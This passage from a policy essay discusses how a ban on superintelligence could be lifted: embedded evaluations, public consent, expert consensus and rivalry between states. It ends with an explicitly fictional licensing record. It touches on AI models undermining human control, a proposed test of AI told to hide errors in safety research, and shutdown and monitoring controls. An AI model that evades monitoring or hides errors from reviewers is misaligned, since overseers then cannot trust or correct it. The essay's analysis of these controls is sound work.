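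OpenAI started its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. If they work full time, they will put in nearly seven times as much effort as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Apollo Research also has the right to describe the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests.

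OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. A team that can see only part of a company may miss a dangerous project in another part.

Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. At present the companies choose the evaluators, agree the terms and decide what to do with the results. A regulator could instead appoint the evaluators and make their access a condition of any licence. The evaluators would then establish the facts, and an elected government would decide how much risk to accept.

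### What could count as public buy-in

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. This is good evidence that Americans had not given their consent in 2025, but it doesn't show what would change their minds. The 64 per cent includes people who might agree as soon as superhuman AI was proven safe and people who might still refuse after every scientist was satisfied.

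To measure consent, a poll would have to describe an actual proposal, because many people would accept "safe superintelligence" but refuse a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. It could ask whether a named company may train a particular system for a stated use, at a stated risk of killing everyone. Support should also last, because companies can pay for persuasive campaigns and AI systems can write them. Two polls a year apart would be harder to sway than one.

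A citizens' panel can test whether people still agree after they have studied the evidence. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although federal rules permitted them. The council appointed a panel of residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. The panel recommended that the research go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in early 1977. The process delayed the scientists by about half a year and gave the decision a legitimacy that federal officials could not have given it.

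Cambridge residents were deciding about laboratories in their own city, but a superintelligence could harm people in every country. A vote in the United States cannot express the consent of people in Kenya or Indonesia. No institution can organise a fair world referendum, so any decision will rest on imperfect consent. A workable minimum would be a vote in the legislature of the developer's country and a vote among the other governments that had joined the ban. The rules for both votes would be set before anyone applies for permission to build.

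### The objection that the conditions are a permanent veto

If 95 per cent of experts must agree, just over 5 per cent can keep the ban in force. Some might do so for reasons unrelated to safety, as happened with whaling. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related criticism in a later essay in his series on alignment. He thinks advocates of restraint can go wrong when they demand a formal proof or near-total consensus, because other threats to humanity continue during a delay, as in Binder's model.

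Carlsmith puts the chance that these other threats destroy humanity's future at about 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose the risk from launching a superintelligence has fallen to 0.5 per cent, and further research reduces it by only 0.02 percentage points a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would keep the ban in place for nearly 25 years, during which the risk from the other threats would add up to more than 2 per cent. If a safe superintelligence would remove those threats, waiting that long would make humanity less safe.

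That result depends on slow research and on a superintelligence that removes old dangers without creating new ones, which Carlsmith does not take for granted. He thinks the early years of a pause would probably reduce the risk much faster than other threats add to it, so he favours several years of restraint under ideal conditions, and perhaps many more. The calculation therefore gives little reason to avoid starting a ban, but good reason to check regularly whether further delay still helps.

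Scher and colleagues would prepare for a pause of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and world leaders could always shorten the pause later. The whaling commission could also have ended its ban, but its members never agreed to do so. A legislature can guard against this by fixing the standard of evidence in advance and giving the regulator a deadline for answering each application. If the regulator refuses an application, it should have to say which requirement the application failed. The developer would then know what to improve, and outsiders could see whether the regulator kept inventing new requirements.

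### The objection that nobody can show safety without building

Biologists faced a milder form of this problem. They could not know how dangerous a new bacterium was until they had made it, so they began with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who edit human genomes can study an edited embryo without starting a pregnancy. In both fields, researchers can do most of the experiment and stop before the step they cannot undo. With AI, that step might come during training, before anyone has decided to release the system.

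Carlsmith recommends granting permission in stages, which he calls "greenlighting". A developer would need approval for each new level of capability, and the restrictions would still apply after every approval. Regulators could adjust their standards as they learned more, or if unapproved projects were catching up. He prefers this to a single long pause that ends when someone declares that researchers have solved the problem.

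Under this approach, regulators always assess a system that is only slightly more capable than one they have already studied. That makes each forecast easier, but it is still hard to assess the first system that is more capable than its examiners. Under the 2025 statement, developers would need a scientific consensus only before the final step, to superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about what researchers should do with the time. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the safety research, since human researchers are few and slow. Scher and colleagues reply that this plan works only if the early systems are already aligned, or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. They consider both unlikely and would halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

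This disagreement depends largely on whether people can find the faults in research by an AI they don't trust. Regulators could test that on existing systems by having an AI write 200 safety analyses, telling it to hide a serious error in half of them, and counting how many of the errors human reviewers found. If reviewers caught nearly all of them even as the AI improved, Carlsmith's plan would look much safer. If they caught fewer with each new model, regulators would have good reason to stop before the next one.

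### The objection that rivals will not wait

A country that bans superintelligence might lose the race to one that doesn't. Many people regard this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the incentives may be different, and illustrates this with invented numbers for two countries.

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the future if humanity survives |
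|---|---|---|
| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% | Your country |
| The rival builds it first | 60% | The rival |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Something in between |

Suppose you give a future shaped by your own country a value of 1, extinction 0, and a future shaped by the rival *v*. If the mixed future is worth the average of the two national ones, restraint by both sides is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Racing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. Restraint is therefore better if *v* is above one-ninth, so you could value the rival's victory at only an eighth of your own and still prefer to wait. But if you expect the rival to race, letting it win is worth at most 0.4, and racing too is the better choice.

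Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will chase a hare instead if they expect the others to do so. Each government's choice then depends on what it believes about the other, which is a good reason to invest in inspections before negotiating a ban. The argument fails if one government thinks superintelligence is harmless, because that government will race whatever its rival does.

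Inspections won't find everything. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1 per cent of the leading developer's computing power could match that developer, if it had paused, in about four and a half years. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, in which case it would take two years. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could probably hold a pause for a few years, but he seriously doubts that it could hold one for decades.

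The ban on heritable genome editing survived He Jiankui's breach of it, but this is only limited reassurance about a ban on superintelligence. He Jiankui edited the embryos of three children, while a single breach of a superintelligence ban could kill everyone. A regulator considering an application should therefore compare the risk of the proposed system with the risk that a less careful project builds superintelligence first. Because any developer can claim that a rival is close behind, intelligence agencies should estimate the second risk without the applicant's involvement.

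Confidentiality is also harder to protect when the decision is international. An aviation regulator can read one manufacturer's confidential designs without passing them to another, but an international body could not easily promise the same to rival states. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned about compliance to both the American and Chinese governments. An American company's safety case might therefore reach the Chinese government, and could help a secret Chinese project if it explained how the system worked. Carlsmith regards this as a serious barrier to any ban that lets cooperating rivals approve new systems.

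Governments could reduce the problem by first approving systems that can be shown to be safe without revealing much about how they were made. If a system runs in a sealed building and can send out only mathematical proofs, inspectors mainly need to examine the building, the proof checker and the switches, and would learn much less about how the company trained its model. The safety argument for a general-purpose agent would have to reveal far more, which is another reason to consider such agents last.

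### An illustrative decision record

The record below is an example of a decision to allow the training and use of one narrow superintelligence. The example is fictional, including the company, the system and all the numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System covered | P-4, from the company Northfield, including every copy. Any retrained version needs a new decision |
| Permitted use | Proving mathematical theorems in one sealed facility. Only proofs accepted by a separate checker may leave |
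| Risk limit | A 1 in 100,000 chance of permanent loss of control during the licence, which is a tenth of the yearly limit for all licensed systems |
| Evidence required | A safety case that holds even if P-4 has bad goals; accurate advance predictions about three earlier models; a full report by evaluators whom the regulator appointed; a successful unannounced shutdown drill |
| Scientific agreement | 95 per cent of computer scientists surveyed agree that the design meets the limit, and 95 per cent of security and competition specialists expect Northfield to comply. Experts without financial ties must reach the same levels |
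| Public buy-in | Two-thirds support for this proposal in two polls a year apart, followed by votes in the national legislature and among the ban's other member states |
| Decision-maker | The regulator recommends, and the legislature decides |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2035, one year after training begins. The ban then applies again unless the legislature renews the licence |
| Grounds for revocation | Any attempt by P-4 to evade monitoring or correction; any output other than a checked proof; false or withheld evidence; a failed drill; loss of the evaluators' access; new research that undermines the safety case |

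The legislature chose a narrow use so that the risk estimate could be based on the facility's design, which engineers can analyse far better than the goals of a superintelligence. Northfield would have to apply again before letting P-4 design medicines, because no proof checker can determine whether a molecule is safe.

Revoking the licence would achieve nothing if people could no longer stop the machine, so the grounds for revocation are early signs of trouble, any one of which is enough. Northfield's own staff might hesitate to shut down a system worth billions, so the regulator would employ the people who control the facility's power supply. They could cut the power without asking the company, and would practise doing so every month.
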